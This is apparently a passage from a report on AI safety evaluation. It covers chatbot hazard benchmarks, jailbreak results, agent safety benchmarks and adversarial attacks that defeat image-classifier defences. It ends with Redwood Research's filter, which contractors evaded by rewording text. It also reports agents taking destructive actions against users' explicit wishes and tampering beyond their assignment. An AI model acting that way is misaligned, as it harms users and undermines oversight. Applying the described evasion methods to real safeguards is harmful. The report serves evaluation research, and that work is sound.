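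Both Mistral models also appeared with a filter on their output, and those versions got a "Good". The grade therefore applies to the whole system, including any filters, so a company that downloads the model alone does not get the safety of the filtered version. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) lists the filtered Mistral Large one grade higher, at "Very Good", possibly because MLCommons updates its results as issues arise.

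The models on the English list all date from 2024, and in June 2026 MLCommons was still offering version 1.0 of the safety test, so the grades are mostly of historical interest to anyone choosing a system now. The French edition of MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model* has grades for only three systems. It lists three more without grades, from xAI, Tencent and NVIDIA, whose providers prohibit benchmarking or asked MLCommons to omit the results.

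MLCommons has since added a draft benchmark for jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safety training. It keeps the same hazards and compares each system's ordinary score with its score under attack. According to MLCommons, all 39 models tested scored worse under attack than in the ordinary test. Stanford HAI reports that some fell by a full grade or more. MLCommons' *Jailbreak T2T Benchmark v0.5* does not name the systems, so its results describe the field as a whole but cannot help a buyer choose between systems.

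A model can also get a good grade for the wrong reason. In a pilot study, Ghosh and colleagues paired images with questions, such as a bottle of bleach with "Should I drink this?". Commercial systems gave unsafe answers less than 1% of the time and open ones up to 14%. But some of the open systems gave safe answers only because they misunderstood the question, which the researchers call being "safe by accident". A more capable version of such a model could do worse on the same test.

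### Where the categories come from

Much of AILuminate's hazard list resembles a criminal code. Its working group started from accepted ideas of what is illegal or harmful and wrote prompts to match. This approach covers harms that have not happened yet, such as a chatbot helping with a radiological weapon, and gives each category a definition that a lawyer can recognise. It also builds in the viewpoint of whoever writes the list. The standard is written in American English, follows US norms, and had no public comment period. It omits social bias, which was still under study, and environmental damage, which its writers thought no prompt could test.

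An earlier list, *Failure Modes in Machine Learning* (2019), drew on research into how machine learning goes wrong. Siva Kumar, O'Brien and colleagues, from Microsoft and Harvard, divided failures by whether someone causes them on purpose. The eleven intentional failures include poisoning the training data, stealing a model through its answers and altering an input to fool it. The six unintentional ones include reward hacking, where a system finds a loophole in the goal it was given, and distributional shift, where the inputs in use no longer resemble those in training. They also include incomplete testing, which is a gap in the tester's own work.

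The split by intention suits engineers, because defences against attackers differ from defences against accidents. But it doesn't separate failures by who gets hurt, so a poisoned medical model and a poisoned film recommender fall into the same category.

Other lists are based on recorded cases. The AI Incident Database, an open collection that human editors check, added 362 incidents in 2025, up from 233 the year before, according to Stanford HAI. A tester can sort such cases into groups and write prompts for each group, so the list reflects harm that has occurred. But the list also has the same gaps as the reporting. The database is biased towards English-language media and prominent cases, and it can't include harms that nobody noticed. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, collects incidents automatically from news in several languages and counted 435 in January 2026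 alone. The counts differ this much because of how the incidents are collected, so the difference is weak evidence of how often AI causes harm.

Microsoft's later list, *Taxonomy of Failure Modes in Agentic AI Systems* (2025), covers agents, which are language models that can take actions such as sending email or running programs. The company's red team, which attacks its products before others do, based the list on its own attacks and on interviews with people who build agents. The list separates security failures from safety failures, and failures specific to agents from those that other AI systems already had.

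Working from cases can reveal failures that a list of crimes would miss. An agent with too much text to keep in memory may summarise the earlier part and lose an instruction such as "confirm before acting". Li, Fung and colleagues (2026), in *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents*, report that this has led agents, without any attacker or malicious request, to take destructive actions against the user's explicit wishes.

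Failures like this are hard to put in a single category. If an agent pays money into the wrong account, for example, the cause may be a malicious web page or a misread invoice, the agent's error is that it paid without asking, and the harm is a financial loss. Testers who use one list must decide which of these facts determines the category, and two teams may decide differently. *ATBench* (2026), a benchmark for agents, avoids the choice by labelling the source of the risk, the way the agent failed and the resulting harm separately. A developer can then check whether most losses of money begin with malicious web pages, which isn't possible with a single list. The drawback is that ten labels for each of the three would give 1,000 combinations, and most test sets would have few or no examples for the majority of them.

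### What 210 benchmarks cover

In *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and sorted them by whether people are aware of the risk being tested and whether they understand it. Of these, 170 (81%) test only risks that people already know and understand, usually with fixed prompts. Another 33 look for new forms of a known risk, for example by generating new jailbreaks automatically. Five deal with problems that researchers have long studied elsewhere in machine learning but rarely treat as safety problems. Only two are designed in a way that could reveal behaviour nobody had anticipated.

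The 81% is less damning than it sounds, because nobody can write a prompt for a risk that nobody has thought of, and so a benchmark with a fixed list will nearly always belong to this group. Yu and colleagues want more exploratory work, such as letting many agents interact and observing the results. It seems right to divide the work this way, with exploratory studies looking for new risks while benchmarks continue to test for known ones.

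Only 34% of the benchmarks state which risks they leave out, which is harder to excuse because doing so takes a paragraph. AILuminate describes its omissions at length. MLCommons also warns on the French page that its tests have only "negative predictive power", meaning that a bad result reveals a weakness but a good one does not establish safety.

Yu and colleagues also found that 79% of the benchmarks rely mainly or only on pass-or-fail rates. Of the 210 benchmarks, 36 distinguish degrees of severity, and 14 of those give a principled reason for their scale. AILuminate's overall score has the same weakness. It counts each violation once, so an answer that helps with vandalism weighs as much as one that helps with nerve gas. The separate hazard grades only partly address this problem.

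Yu and colleagues describe their counts as indicative, so these percentages are only a rough guide. They stopped adding benchmarks once further ones showed no new patterns, which is a common method in qualitative research but does not produce a random sample.

### Weighting failures by how often people ask

AILuminate has 1,000 prompts for each hazard, but users don't ask about each hazard equally often. To estimate what happens in use, Yu and colleagues multiply the rate at which a model fails to refuse by the share of real queries that fall into the category:

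calibrated frequency = (1 − refusal rate) × prevalence

They illustrate the formula with Claude 3 Haiku, an older model from Anthropic. The refusal rates come from the AIR 2024 benchmark, and the prevalences come from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. Two of the four rows in their table contain a mistake. The table below restates their figures per 100,000 queries and adds two recalculations.

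| Category | Refusal rate, as printed | Queries in the category | Result, as printed | Formula applied to the printed inputs | Corrected result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 0.978 | 50 | 1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| Hate and toxicity | 0.951 | 140 | 7 | 6.9 | 6.9 |
| Violence and extremism | 0.806 | 790 | 1,150 | 153 | 120 |
| Sexual content | 0.848 | 5,930 | 120 | 901 | 1,150 |

The printed result for violence can't be right at any refusal rate, because it has 1,150 failures out of only 790 queries. The paper's appendix gives refusal rates of 0.848 for violence and 0.806 for sexual content, the reverse of the table. With those rates, violence has 0.152 · 790 = 120 failures and sexual content has 0.194 · 5,930 = 1,150. The table evidently has the two rows' refusal rates and results swapped, but not their prevalences.

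The mistake reverses the ranking of violence and sexual content. Exposure from sexual content is actually nearly ten times that from violence, but the printed figures show violence as the largest source, at nearly ten times sexual content. Yu and colleagues repeat the wrong figure for violence in their text. The correction makes their main point slightly clearer, because refusal rates between 0.81 and 0.98 look similar, while the corrected exposures differ by a factor of about 1,000.

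More seriously, the formula assumes that a model refuses real queries as often as it refuses the benchmark's prompts, although testers usually write prompts to be difficult. It also counts every answer that isn't a refusal as harmful. And it leaves out severity, as Yu and colleagues point out. In a sum of the four corrected results, sexual content would make up 90% of the total and self-harm about 0.1%, but few people would rank their importance that way. Requests for help with weapons are presumably rarer still, yet models are tested on them because of the few people who make them in earnest.

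Severity needs a separate factor, and Yu and colleagues try adding one for copyright. They take a failure rate of 0.6% for GPT-4 Turbo and assume that the platform handles 3.6 million queries a year, that 1% of queries are relevant attempts, that 0.2% of infringements lead to legal action, and that a case costs about $31,600. The product is roughly $14,000 a year, which they round to $10,000 as an order of magnitude. Every factor is a rough guess, but critics can identify which one they think is wrong, which they can't do with a pass rate alone.

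Their most telling example concerns American teenagers who talk to chatbots about suicide attempts. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5 both gave inadequate answers in 12.5% of the test conversations. Yu and colleagues nevertheless estimate the potential harm from GPT-5.6 Sol at about 14 times that from Claude Sonnet 5, mainly because they put ChatGPT's share of such users at 59% and Claude's at 3%. Such weighting is useful for showing where an improvement would reach the most people, but the difference in estimated harm is not evidence that one model is worse than the other.

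We can also learn little about deliberate misuse from prevalence. A person who wants a forbidden answer will ask in whatever category the model handles badly, even if ordinary users rarely ask such questions.

### Forty benchmarks for agents

In May 2026, Li and colleagues tested whether agents that do well on one safety benchmark tend to do well on others, as they should if the benchmarks measure a general quality called safety. They catalogued 40 benchmarks that had appeared since 2023 and compared them against ten categories of risk. The benchmarks covered most of the categories, but often in little depth. They focused more on outside dangers, such as malicious users and planted instructions, than on dangers that arise in the agent itself.

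Many of the 40 measure safety without checking whether the agent still completes its tasks. AILuminate has the same problem with refusals, and it is worse for agents because an agent that does nothing is perfectly safe but useless.

Li and colleagues ran twelve models on four benchmarks to see how far the tests agree. The benchmarks covered three risks: carrying out harmful requests, obeying malicious instructions hidden in material such as web pages or emails, and breaking rules to reach a goal. They compared the rankings with Kendall's W, a statistic that is 1 when all rankings are identical and 0 when there is no agreement. W was 0.10, whereas four random rankings would average 0.25, so the models' order on one benchmark did not help predict their order on the others. The p-value was 0.94, so unrelated rankings would show at least this much agreement about 94% of the time.

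With twelve models, a weak relationship could easily go unnoticed. The result also doesn't show that any of the four benchmarks is bad, because a model may refuse harmful requests from its user but follow harmful instructions on a web page, and two good tests would then rank it differently. Some of the disagreement may still come from the tests themselves, which differ in their scoring and in how realistic their simulated environments are. Li and colleagues find that realism affects how safe an agent appears. In either case, a good rank on one benchmark isn't evidence about a risk it doesn't test, so a buyer comparing models for safety needs to specify which risk matters.

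### What a fixed list is good for

Despite these criticisms, fixed lists serve three purposes in testing language models that free exploration serves badly.

A fixed list makes systems comparable. When two red-teamers attack two models, they try different things, so a difference in their results may reflect their own skill. AILuminate gives every system the same prompts and has the same jury judge the answers, so a large difference in results most likely comes from the systems.

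Grading by hazard category also lets outsiders hold a developer to account, because MLCommons publishes its definitions before testing, so a company can't redefine hate speech after seeing its result. Under the rules Ghosh and colleagues describe, a company that advertises a grade must also sell the system that earned it, with the same weights, instructions and filters, and a breach can lead to a permanent ban. These rules bind only the companies that take part, though, and Stanford HAI finds that the leading developers rarely report results on benchmarks for responsible AI.

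Finally, a list of hazard categories helps developers fix their systems. A developer whose system gets a "Fair" for privacy knows to read its answers about privacy first. CheckList's list of capabilities helped its users similarly.

These advantages diminish as developers work through the list. On HELM Safety, an older collection of safety tests, Stanford HAI reports that most models from 2024 and 2025 score between 0.90 and 0.98, too close together to show meaningful differences. The models may all have become safe in the ways that HELM Safety tests, or developers may have learned what it rewards. The scores alone cannot show which explanation is right, but testing the models on new prompts in the same categories could. AILuminate keeps prompts in reserve for this purpose.

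The strongest criticism, which Yu and colleagues also make, is that people mistake a high score for general safety. This is an objection to how people read the score, and it would be much weaker if every result came with a list of the kinds of failure it doesn't cover. New prompts can't fix those omissions, because somebody has to notice each missing kind of failure and add a category for it.

### Harmful actions nobody asked for

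AILuminate's prompts all come from a user who wants something harmful or is vulnerable to harm, and the benchmark tests whether the system complies. An agent can also cause harm during a permitted task by doing something nobody requested. Testers who score only refusals or only task completion will miss this harm.

One of Li and colleagues' ten risk categories covers harm of this kind, such as an agent deleting files as a by-product of a legitimate job. They report that even the safest agent on ToolEmu, a 2024 benchmark, failed in its use of tools 23.9% of the time.

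Suppose testers give two versions of an agent the same permitted task in a simulation, and both finish it equally often. The testers also count the runs in which the agent tampers with a system outside its assignment, and find 5 out of 100 for the old version and 20 out of 100 for the new one. The counts would depend on how the testers built the simulation, so they would not measure how often either version would tamper in use. But a developer would want to know about a fourfold rise before release, and would miss it without the added category.

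## Image classifiers under corruption tests and attacks

An image classifier takes the colour values of a picture and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "cat" or "lorry". People have already labelled the test pictures, so researchers don't need other models to judge the answers. Because a picture consists of numbers, an attacker can use the gradient to change it by tiny amounts, which is much harder with words. Researchers have therefore been able to test the same kind of network both by category and by attack.

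Most of this work uses two collections of labelled photographs, ImageNet and CIFAR-10. ImageNet has 1,000 classes. CIFAR-10 has ten, and its pictures are only 32 by 32 pixels. Each pixel has three colour values, so each picture consists of 3,072 numbers.

### Fifteen kinds of damage

Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, built a benchmark called ImageNet-C by damaging ImageNet's validation pictures with a program. Its failure categories are 15 kinds of damage in four families:

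- Noise: Gaussian noise (common in dim light), shot noise (from the graininess of light itself) and impulse noise (scattered wrong pixels)
- Blur: defocus, frosted glass, motion and zoom
- Weather: snow, frost, fog and changes in brightness
- Digital: changes in contrast, elastic stretching, pixelation and JPEG compression

Each of the 15 kinds of corruption has five levels of severity, so every image has 75 corrupted versions. The program varies the corruptions where possible. For example, each fog cloud is different. Hendrycks and Dietterich also made an edition for CIFAR-10, called CIFAR-10-C.

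Let E(s, c) be the share of pictures that a classifier gets wrong under damage c at severity s. The corruption error for that damage is

CE(c) = [E(1, c) + … + E(5, c)] for the classifier ÷ [E(1, c) + … + E(5, c)] for AlexNet

Some kinds of corruption make objects harder to recognize than others. Fog, for example, hides an object more often than a change in brightness does. A classifier's error on each kind is therefore divided by the error of AlexNet, a network from 2012. The average of these ratios over the 15 kinds is the mean corruption error (mCE), which is 100% for AlexNet by definition.

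ResNet-50, a later network, got 23.9% of the undamaged pictures wrong, against 43.5% for AlexNet, and its mCE was 76.7%. It improved most on brightness, with a corruption error of 57%, and least on frosted glass, with 89%. But a low mCE can come from good clean accuracy alone, because a network that makes fewer mistakes on clean pictures will usually make fewer on damaged ones too, even if damage raises its error rate just as much. Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore also subtract each network's clean error before dividing. As a made-up example, if some kind of damage raised AlexNet's error to 80% and ResNet-50's to 64%, the corruption error would be 64/80 = 80%, which looks like an improvement. But errors would have risen by 36.5 points for AlexNet and 40.1 for ResNet-50, a ratio of 110%, so ResNet-50 would have lost more accuracy. On the real data, this relative measure barely changed between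 AlexNet and ResNet, and may even have got worse.

The mCE weights every kind of corruption equally, so it can rank networks but can't predict how often one will fail in use. CheckList's failure rates have the same limitation.

### Searching for the worst change

In a corruption test, the program that adds snow to an image uses no information about the network under test. An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly to make a particular network misclassify it.

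The perturbation set defines which changes an attacker may make to a picture. The most common one for CIFAR-10 lets the attacker change every colour value by at most ε = 8/255, which is 8 steps on the usual scale from 0 to 255. The changed picture looks the same to a person. A classifier's robust accuracy is the share of test pictures that it labels correctly under every allowed change.

The standard search is projected gradient descent, or PGD. It needs a quantity to increase, and the usual choice is the cross-entropy loss L = −log p, where p is the probability that the network gives the correct label. L is near 0 when the network is confident and right, and it grows as p shrinks. PGD starts from a random point x₀ in the perturbation set and repeats

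xᵢ₊₁ = Proj(xᵢ + α · sign(∇L(xᵢ)))

The sign function keeps only the direction of the gradient ∇L for each colour value, +1 or −1, so every value moves by the full step α. Moving the less important values by smaller amounts would gain nothing, because the limit applies to each value separately. Proj, the projection, is the same clipping as in the search on the two-unit network. (Despite the name, the search climbs.)

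A picture with three colour values is enough to follow the calculation. Take the values a = 120, b = 100 and c = 60, and a classifier that chooses between "cat" and "dog" by the margin

m = 0.1a − 0.2b + 0.1c + 4

The classifier outputs "cat", the correct label, when m is positive, and p = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵐ). Here m = 12 − 20 + 6 + 4 = 2, so p is 88%. With a limit of 8, the allowed ranges are 112 to 128, 92 to 108, and 52 to 68. Suppose the random start is (122, 95, 53). The gradient there is about (−0.008, +0.015, −0.008), so its signs are (−1, +1, −1). With α = 3, the first step gives (119, 98, 50). The third value is below its allowed range, so the projection raises it to 52.

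| Step | a | b | c | Margin m | Loss L |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| start | 122 | 95 | 53 | 2.5 | 0.08 |
| 1 | 119 | 98 | 52 | 1.5 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 116 | 101 | 52 | 0.6 | 0.44 |
| 3 | 113 | 104 | 52 | −0.3 | 0.85 |
| 4 | 112 | 107 | 52 | −1.0 | 1.31 |
| 5 | 112 | 108 | 52 | −1.2 | 1.46 |

The third step produces a picture that the classifier labels "dog". The search can stall on a real network, so testers repeat it from new random starts and count the original picture as vulnerable if any run succeeds.

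Random noise of the same size as an attack would almost never fool a classifier on a full-sized picture. A simple classifier might add up the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 picture with weights of equal size w, some positive and some negative. An attack that moves every value by ε in the harmful direction lowers the margin by 3,072·ε·w. Noise drawn uniformly between −ε and ε mostly cancels out, and its effect has a standard deviation of ε·w·√(3,072/3) = 32·ε·w. The attack thus moves the margin 96 times as far as noise typically does. Real networks are more complicated than a sum, but this is the main reason a network can cope with visible noise and still fail under an invisible attack.

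### Why AutoAttack combines four attacks

Multiplying the small classifier's margin m by 100 leaves every decision unchanged, because the sign of m stays the same. But m at the random start is now 250, and the gradient contains the factor 1 − p, which is about 10⁻¹⁰⁹. A computer working at ordinary precision rounds this to zero, so the search doesn't move, as happened at the centre of the two-unit network's square. The classifier appears to resist PGD only because its margin was rescaled.

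In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) attacked a published defence, a classifier whose gradients were almost all exactly zero. Its accuracy was 81.30% on unaltered pictures and 79.67% under a PGD attack on the cross-entropy loss, but it fell to 41.16% when the attack used a different loss.

The new loss, the difference of logits ratio, uses the network's raw scores before they are turned into probabilities. In its basic form, it subtracts the best wrong label's score from the correct label's, divides by the gap between the highest and third-highest scores, and changes the sign. If the scores are 10, 6 and 2 and the first label is correct, the loss is −(10 − 6)/(10 − 2) = −0.5. Multiplying all the scores by 100 leaves the loss at −0.5, and the gradient no longer vanishes.

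Croce and Hein built AutoAttack, a package of four attacks that needs no tuning. Two are versions of projected gradient descent (PGD) that use different loss functions. Both start with a large step and halve it when progress slows. The third, FAB, searches for the smallest change that alters the label. The fourth, Square Attack, tries random changes and keeps those that help, without using gradients. An image counts as correctly classified only if the classifier still labels it correctly under all four attacks.

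The table gives the accuracy, in per cent, of four CIFAR-10 defences under each attack. Adversarial training, from Madry and colleagues, trains the network on attacked pictures. Pang and colleagues changed the training loss. K-winners-take-all, from Xiao and colleagues, keeps only the largest values in each layer and sets the others to zero. Wang and Zhang published the fourth defence in 2019.

| Defence | No attack | PGD, cross-entropy | PGD, new loss | FAB | Square | All four | Defenders' figure |
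|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 87.14 | 44.75 | 44.28 | 44.75 | 53.10 | 44.04 | 47.04 |
| Changed training loss | 93.52 | 89.48 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 35.82 | 0.00 | 31.4 |
| Wang and Zhang | 92.82 | 69.62 | 29.73 | 29.10 | 66.77 | 26.93 | 66.9 |
| K-winners-take-all | 79.28 | 39.99 | 32.34 | 79.28 | 20.44 | 18.50 | 52.4 |

A tester using only the cross-entropy attack on the second defence would have reported a robust accuracy of 89.48%, when the true figure is zero. FAB works well against the first three defences but fails completely against the fourth. In the third row, the four attacks together leave a lower accuracy than any one of them alone, because they succeed on different pictures.

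Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 networks without random components. Accuracy under AutoAttack was lower than the defenders had published for 48 of them, and more than 10 percentage points lower for 13. For the remaining network, accuracy was 52.84% under AutoAttack and 52.81% in the defenders' own test, which used PGD with 180 random starts of 200 steps each.

### Defences that hid the gradient

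AutoAttack came after several years in which people published defences and others soon broke them. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. All nine claimed to withstand an attacker who knows everything about the network except its random choices. Seven worked by making the gradient useless, so gradient searches no longer found the inputs that fooled the network, although those inputs still existed. Athalye and colleagues broke six of the seven completely and one partially.

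Thermometer encoding is a defence that replaces each colour value with a row of ones and zeros, so that 0.66 on a ten-level scale becomes 1111110000. Raising the value to 0.69 changes nothing, and the next digit flips only above 0.7. Because the encoding is flat almost everywhere, a gradient-based attack cannot tell which way to change the image. Its designers knew this and developed an attack specifically for the encoding. A network that combined the encoding with adversarial training kept 80% accuracy under that attack.

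Athalye and colleagues used the real encoding to compute the network's answer, but replaced its staircase function with a smooth ramp to compute the gradient. The resulting gradient was slightly wrong each time, but following it over many steps still led to inputs the network misclassified. The attack reduced accuracy to 30% for a network that combined the encoding with adversarial training, which was worse than adversarial training alone. Without adversarial training, the encoding's accuracy fell from a claimed 50% to 0%, no better than an ordinary network.

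Other defences changed the picture at random before classifying it, so the gradient was different each time. One resized the picture at random and added a border of random width. The strongest attack its designers tried reduced its accuracy to 32.8%, and they dismissed a stronger attack as "computationally impossible". Athalye and colleagues averaged the gradient over many random draws and reduced the accuracy to 0%.

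Adversarial training withstood the attacks, with an accuracy of 47%. Two years later, AutoAttack lowered that accuracy by about three more points, a small drop compared with others reported in this literature.

The defenders' own results often showed signs that their attacks were too weak. Images made to fool a different network lowered the thermometer network's accuracy to 67%, while an attack with full knowledge of the network lowered it only to 80%. An attacker who knows more should never do worse. Athalye and colleagues list this discrepancy as one of five warning signs. The others are that a single large step works better than many small ones, that attacks allowed unlimited changes don't always succeed, that random sampling finds adversarial examples where the gradient search does not, and that a larger ε doesn't help the attacker.

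Researchers then began to take it as proof that a defence was genuine if it showed none of these five signs. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, object that the signs don't cover every way of hiding a gradient, particularly in defences that add random noise. Athalye and colleagues had made the same point when they drew up the list.

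### Thirteen defences and the attacks made for them

By 2020 most defenders tested their work against adaptive attacks, which someone designs with a particular defence in mind. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, asked whether these tests were good enough. They chose thirteen defences from three leading conferences, studied the papers and code, and built a new attack for each. All thirteen did worse than their inventors had claimed. One was for speech recognition, and several others were detectors that reject suspicious pictures, so not every result is a simple accuracy. Six that are comparable, all on CIFAR-10:

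| Defence | Idea | Accuracy claimed (%) | After the new attack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| K-winners-take-all, with adversarial training | Keep only the largest values in each layer | 50.0 | 0.16 |
| Error-correcting codes | Several networks, each answering a different yes-or-no question | 57 | under 5 |
| Ensemble diversity | Several networks that disagree about the wrong labels | 48.4 | 0 |
| ME-Net, with adversarial training | Delete random pixels and rebuild the picture | 50 | 32 |
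| Mixup inference | Blend the picture with others before classifying it | about 57 | 43.9 |
| Asymmetrical adversarial training | One detector for each class | 55 | 37 |

The limit on changes was about 8/255 in every row except ensemble diversity, where it was 0.01, about a third as large. Some defences had some value, but the blending in the mixup defence added almost nothing, because the network inside it had already reached 42.5% without blending. ME-Net and k-winners-take-all scored lower than adversarial training alone.

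The attack on ensemble diversity used hardly anything new. Tramèr and colleagues started from the defenders' own evaluation and improved it one piece at a time:

| Attack | Accuracy left (%) |
|---|---|
| As published: 10 steps of ε/10 | 48 |
| Steps three times as large | 26 |
| 50 steps | 20 |
| 250 steps | 10 |
| Three random starts for each picture | 7 |
| Adding an attack of a different kind | 5 |
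| Repeating that attack | 0 |

The published attack was weak because its ten steps of ε/10 add up to only ε, while the allowed range for each colour value is 2ε wide. A search that starts near the wrong edge therefore can't reach the other one. At 250 steps the attack seemed to have reached its limit, because further steps made no difference, and a careful tester might have stopped there and reported 10%. The attack that fully succeeded starts from a badly distorted picture that the network already gets wrong, and moves along the boundary between right and wrong answers towards the original.

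The k-winners-take-all defence was hard to attack because its loss jumps up and down over tiny distances, so the gradient at any one point is a poor guide to the loss nearby. Tramèr and colleagues instead averaged the gradient over 20,000 random nearby points. Their attack reduced accuracy to 0.16%, whereas AutoAttack had reduced it to 18.50% on a version of this defence, though the two teams may not have tested the same trained network.

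Tramèr and colleagues conclude that no automated tool can evaluate defences comprehensively, because for any fixed attack somebody can build a defence that stops only that attack. This argument is convincing for a fixed package like AutoAttack. It is weaker for a program that reads a defence's code and writes a new attack for it, since Tramèr and colleagues did the same themselves.

### What a robust accuracy means

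Under AutoAttack, an adversarially trained network correctly classifies 44.04% of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test pictures. It fails on 5,596, including 1,286 that it misclassifies without any attack. AutoAttack found no successful attack on the other 4,404, but one may exist, so 44.04% is an upper limit on the network's true robust accuracy. How close that limit is to the true value depends on how hard the attackers tried. A proof can supply a lower limit, as it did for one classifier of handwritten digits with 93.96% accuracy under attack and 93.32% proven.

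This is why the main public ranking, introduced in *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), restricts its entries. It runs AutoAttack on every network and excludes those that have zero gradients, contain random components, or run their own optimisation before classifying an image, because standard attacks on these are unreliable. The leaderboard also flags AutoAttack results that look doubtful and records a lower figure if anyone finds a stronger attack. The restrictions make the ceilings more believable but exclude some defences that might work.

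In the 2021 edition of RobustBench, the best CIFAR-10 network had 92.23% accuracy on unaltered pictures and 66.56% under attack. The ranking has since changed. In July 2026, *VanillaBench* (2026) still described RobustBench as the most widely used benchmark of its kind, but criticised it for listing only robust networks. It compared these with ordinary networks and found that the most recent robust ones had come closer to ordinary accuracy on unaltered pictures than early ones had. A substantial gap remained, particularly on CIFAR-100, a harder collection with 100 classes. A developer who wants protection from attacks therefore still has to accept more mistakes on unaltered pictures.

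### How far the two kinds of test agree

RobustBench also ranks networks on corruptions, in separate tables. The corruption score is a network's accuracy averaged over all kinds and severities of corruption, without dividing by AlexNet's errors. These corruptions are chosen without regard to the network being tested. Attacks are tailored to the network, and its score under attack is an upper bound on its worst-case accuracy.

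Worst-case accuracy sets a lower limit on average accuracy when both cover the same set of perturbations. If a network gave the right label for 60% of pictures under every change of up to 8/255, it would be right on at least 60% with random noise of that size. But an attack result of 60% doesn't establish this limit, because the true robust accuracy could be lower. Most of ImageNet-C also lies outside the perturbation set. Fog or heavy blur, for example, changes many colour values by far more than 8 steps out of 255.

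Stronger attacks had already defeated the defence known as adversarial logit pairing when Hendrycks and Dietterich tried it on a second benchmark, ImageNet-P. This benchmark consists of short sequences in which a picture slides, tilts or brightens a little from frame to frame, and the score depends on how often the classifier's label changes. The defence made the labels substantially steadier. A developer who had looked only at attack results would have rejected it, although it could be a good choice for a camera on a moving vehicle even if it would be a poor one against an attacker.

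### Changes outside the perturbation set

Robustness to one perturbation set need not carry over to another, even if both contain only small changes. Besides its limit of 8/255 on the change to each colour value, RobustBench uses a separate limit of 0.5 on the overall length of the change (the square root of the sum of its squares). Moving all 3,072 values by 8/255 gives a length of √3,072 · 8/255 ≈ 1.74, more than three times the length limit. But the length limit allows an attacker to move a single value by 0.5, about 16 times the per-value limit. Both limits exclude many changes that a person would barely notice, such as shifting a picture with sharp edges sideways by one pixel.

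*Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (Kang, Sun and colleagues, 2019) introduced ImageNet-UA, a test that attacks ImageNet classifiers in ways they did not meet in training. Four of the attacks were new. The defences of the time gave little protection. Athalye and colleagues had already found adversarial training sound within its own perturbation set, but noted that a network trained only on changes capped per colour value gains limited robustness to changes measured in other ways.

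Croce and colleagues cite work showing that training a network against small changes to images can also protect it against kinds of change it has not seen. They call robustness to small changes necessary but not sufficient, which seems the right reading of the mixed evidence from 2019 to 2021.

Corruption tests also become less informative about unfamiliar damage when developers train on them. Hendrycks and Dietterich discourage training on ImageNet-C's 15 kinds of damage, since a good score would then be weak evidence of how a network handles any other kind. They report earlier experiments in which training on one kind of blur did not prepare a network for other kinds. Kang and colleagues' attacks likewise stopped being unforeseen once they were published. Developers can now train on them, so a tester who wants to know how a network handles an unforeseen attack has to invent another.

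## Redwood Research's injury classifier

Attackers of image classifiers had to stay within a small perturbation set, and even the best defences of the time failed on a large share of the images. *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix et al., 2022) describes a more ambitious experiment at Redwood Research, a non-profit AI safety lab. Attackers could write any text they liked, and the team hoped to build a system that almost never failed. The team used injuries in fiction as a harmless stand-in for the kind of mistake that a powerful AI system must not make even once.

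### A story-writer and a filter

A language model reads three sentences of fan fiction and writes a fourth, which must not introduce a new injury or reveal that an existing one is worse than the reader would have expected. Anything at least as bad as a bruise or a cut counts as an injury, and so do illness and death. No program can check this reliably, so people had to label the examples. In the interview *Training for Very High Reliability* (Filan, 2022), Ziegler gave two reasons the team wanted such a task: real requirements are often just as fuzzy, and researchers with an automatic checker might be tempted to use it far more often than anyone could consult human judges.

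The team trained the story-writer on fan fiction and did not change it afterward. A second, smaller network, the classifier, estimates the probability that each proposed sentence contains an injury. If the probability is above a threshold, the system discards the sentence and the story-writer generates another, up to 100 times.

A sentence passed the final filter only if its score was below 0.18%. To set this threshold, Ziegler and colleagues paid people to compare filtered sentences with unfiltered ones. They chose the lowest threshold at which they were confident that readers would prefer the filtered sentence at least 48% of the time, with ties counting as half. In a final check on 5,000 prompts the figure was just over 49%, so filtering reduced quality by almost nothing. It did require more computation, because the filter discarded between 50% and 60% of the proposals and the story-writer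 therefore produced 2 to 2.5 sentences for each one it kept.

Ziegler agreed with Filan that the filter could be cautious with little loss because a story can continue in many acceptable ways. Throwing away half of the good answers would probably do much more harm in a task that has few of them.

### Three rounds of attack

The team trained the baseline classifier on 166,210 labelled snippets, each a three-sentence prompt followed by one more sentence. They then attacked the classifier in three rounds and retrained it after each.

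In the first round, contractors wrote snippets by hand while watching the classifier's score. They could submit a snippet if its score fell below 5% and they believed it described an injury. In the second round, the language model GPT-3 reworded those snippets, and people labelled the versions that got past the classifier.

For the third round, the team built a rewriting tool. A contractor started from a snippet that described an injury, and the tool used the gradient to highlight the words that probably affected the score most. When the contractor clicked on a word, the tool offered plausible replacements, sorted by how far each would lower the score. This is close to the gradient attacks on images, except that a person does the projection by making sure the text still describes an injury.

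One example in the paper begins with a narrator who expects to search through more than a hundred bodies in a ruined building. The classifier scored it at 67%. After 23 minutes of substitutions, the score was 0.2%. The edited text, which described the narrator "tearing around like a hundred mummified rotting bodies" in a maze, still mentioned bodies but was less fluent.

The three rounds added 1,492, 12,514 and 4,904 snippets to the training data. The team removed an equal number of ordinary snippets each time, so that a later classifier could not do better just because it was trained on more text.

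### The price of one failure

The team drew 100,033 new snippets at random to measure ordinary performance. Two people labelled each one, and a third settled disagreements. The baseline classifier missed two of the 2,447 snippets that contained an injury.

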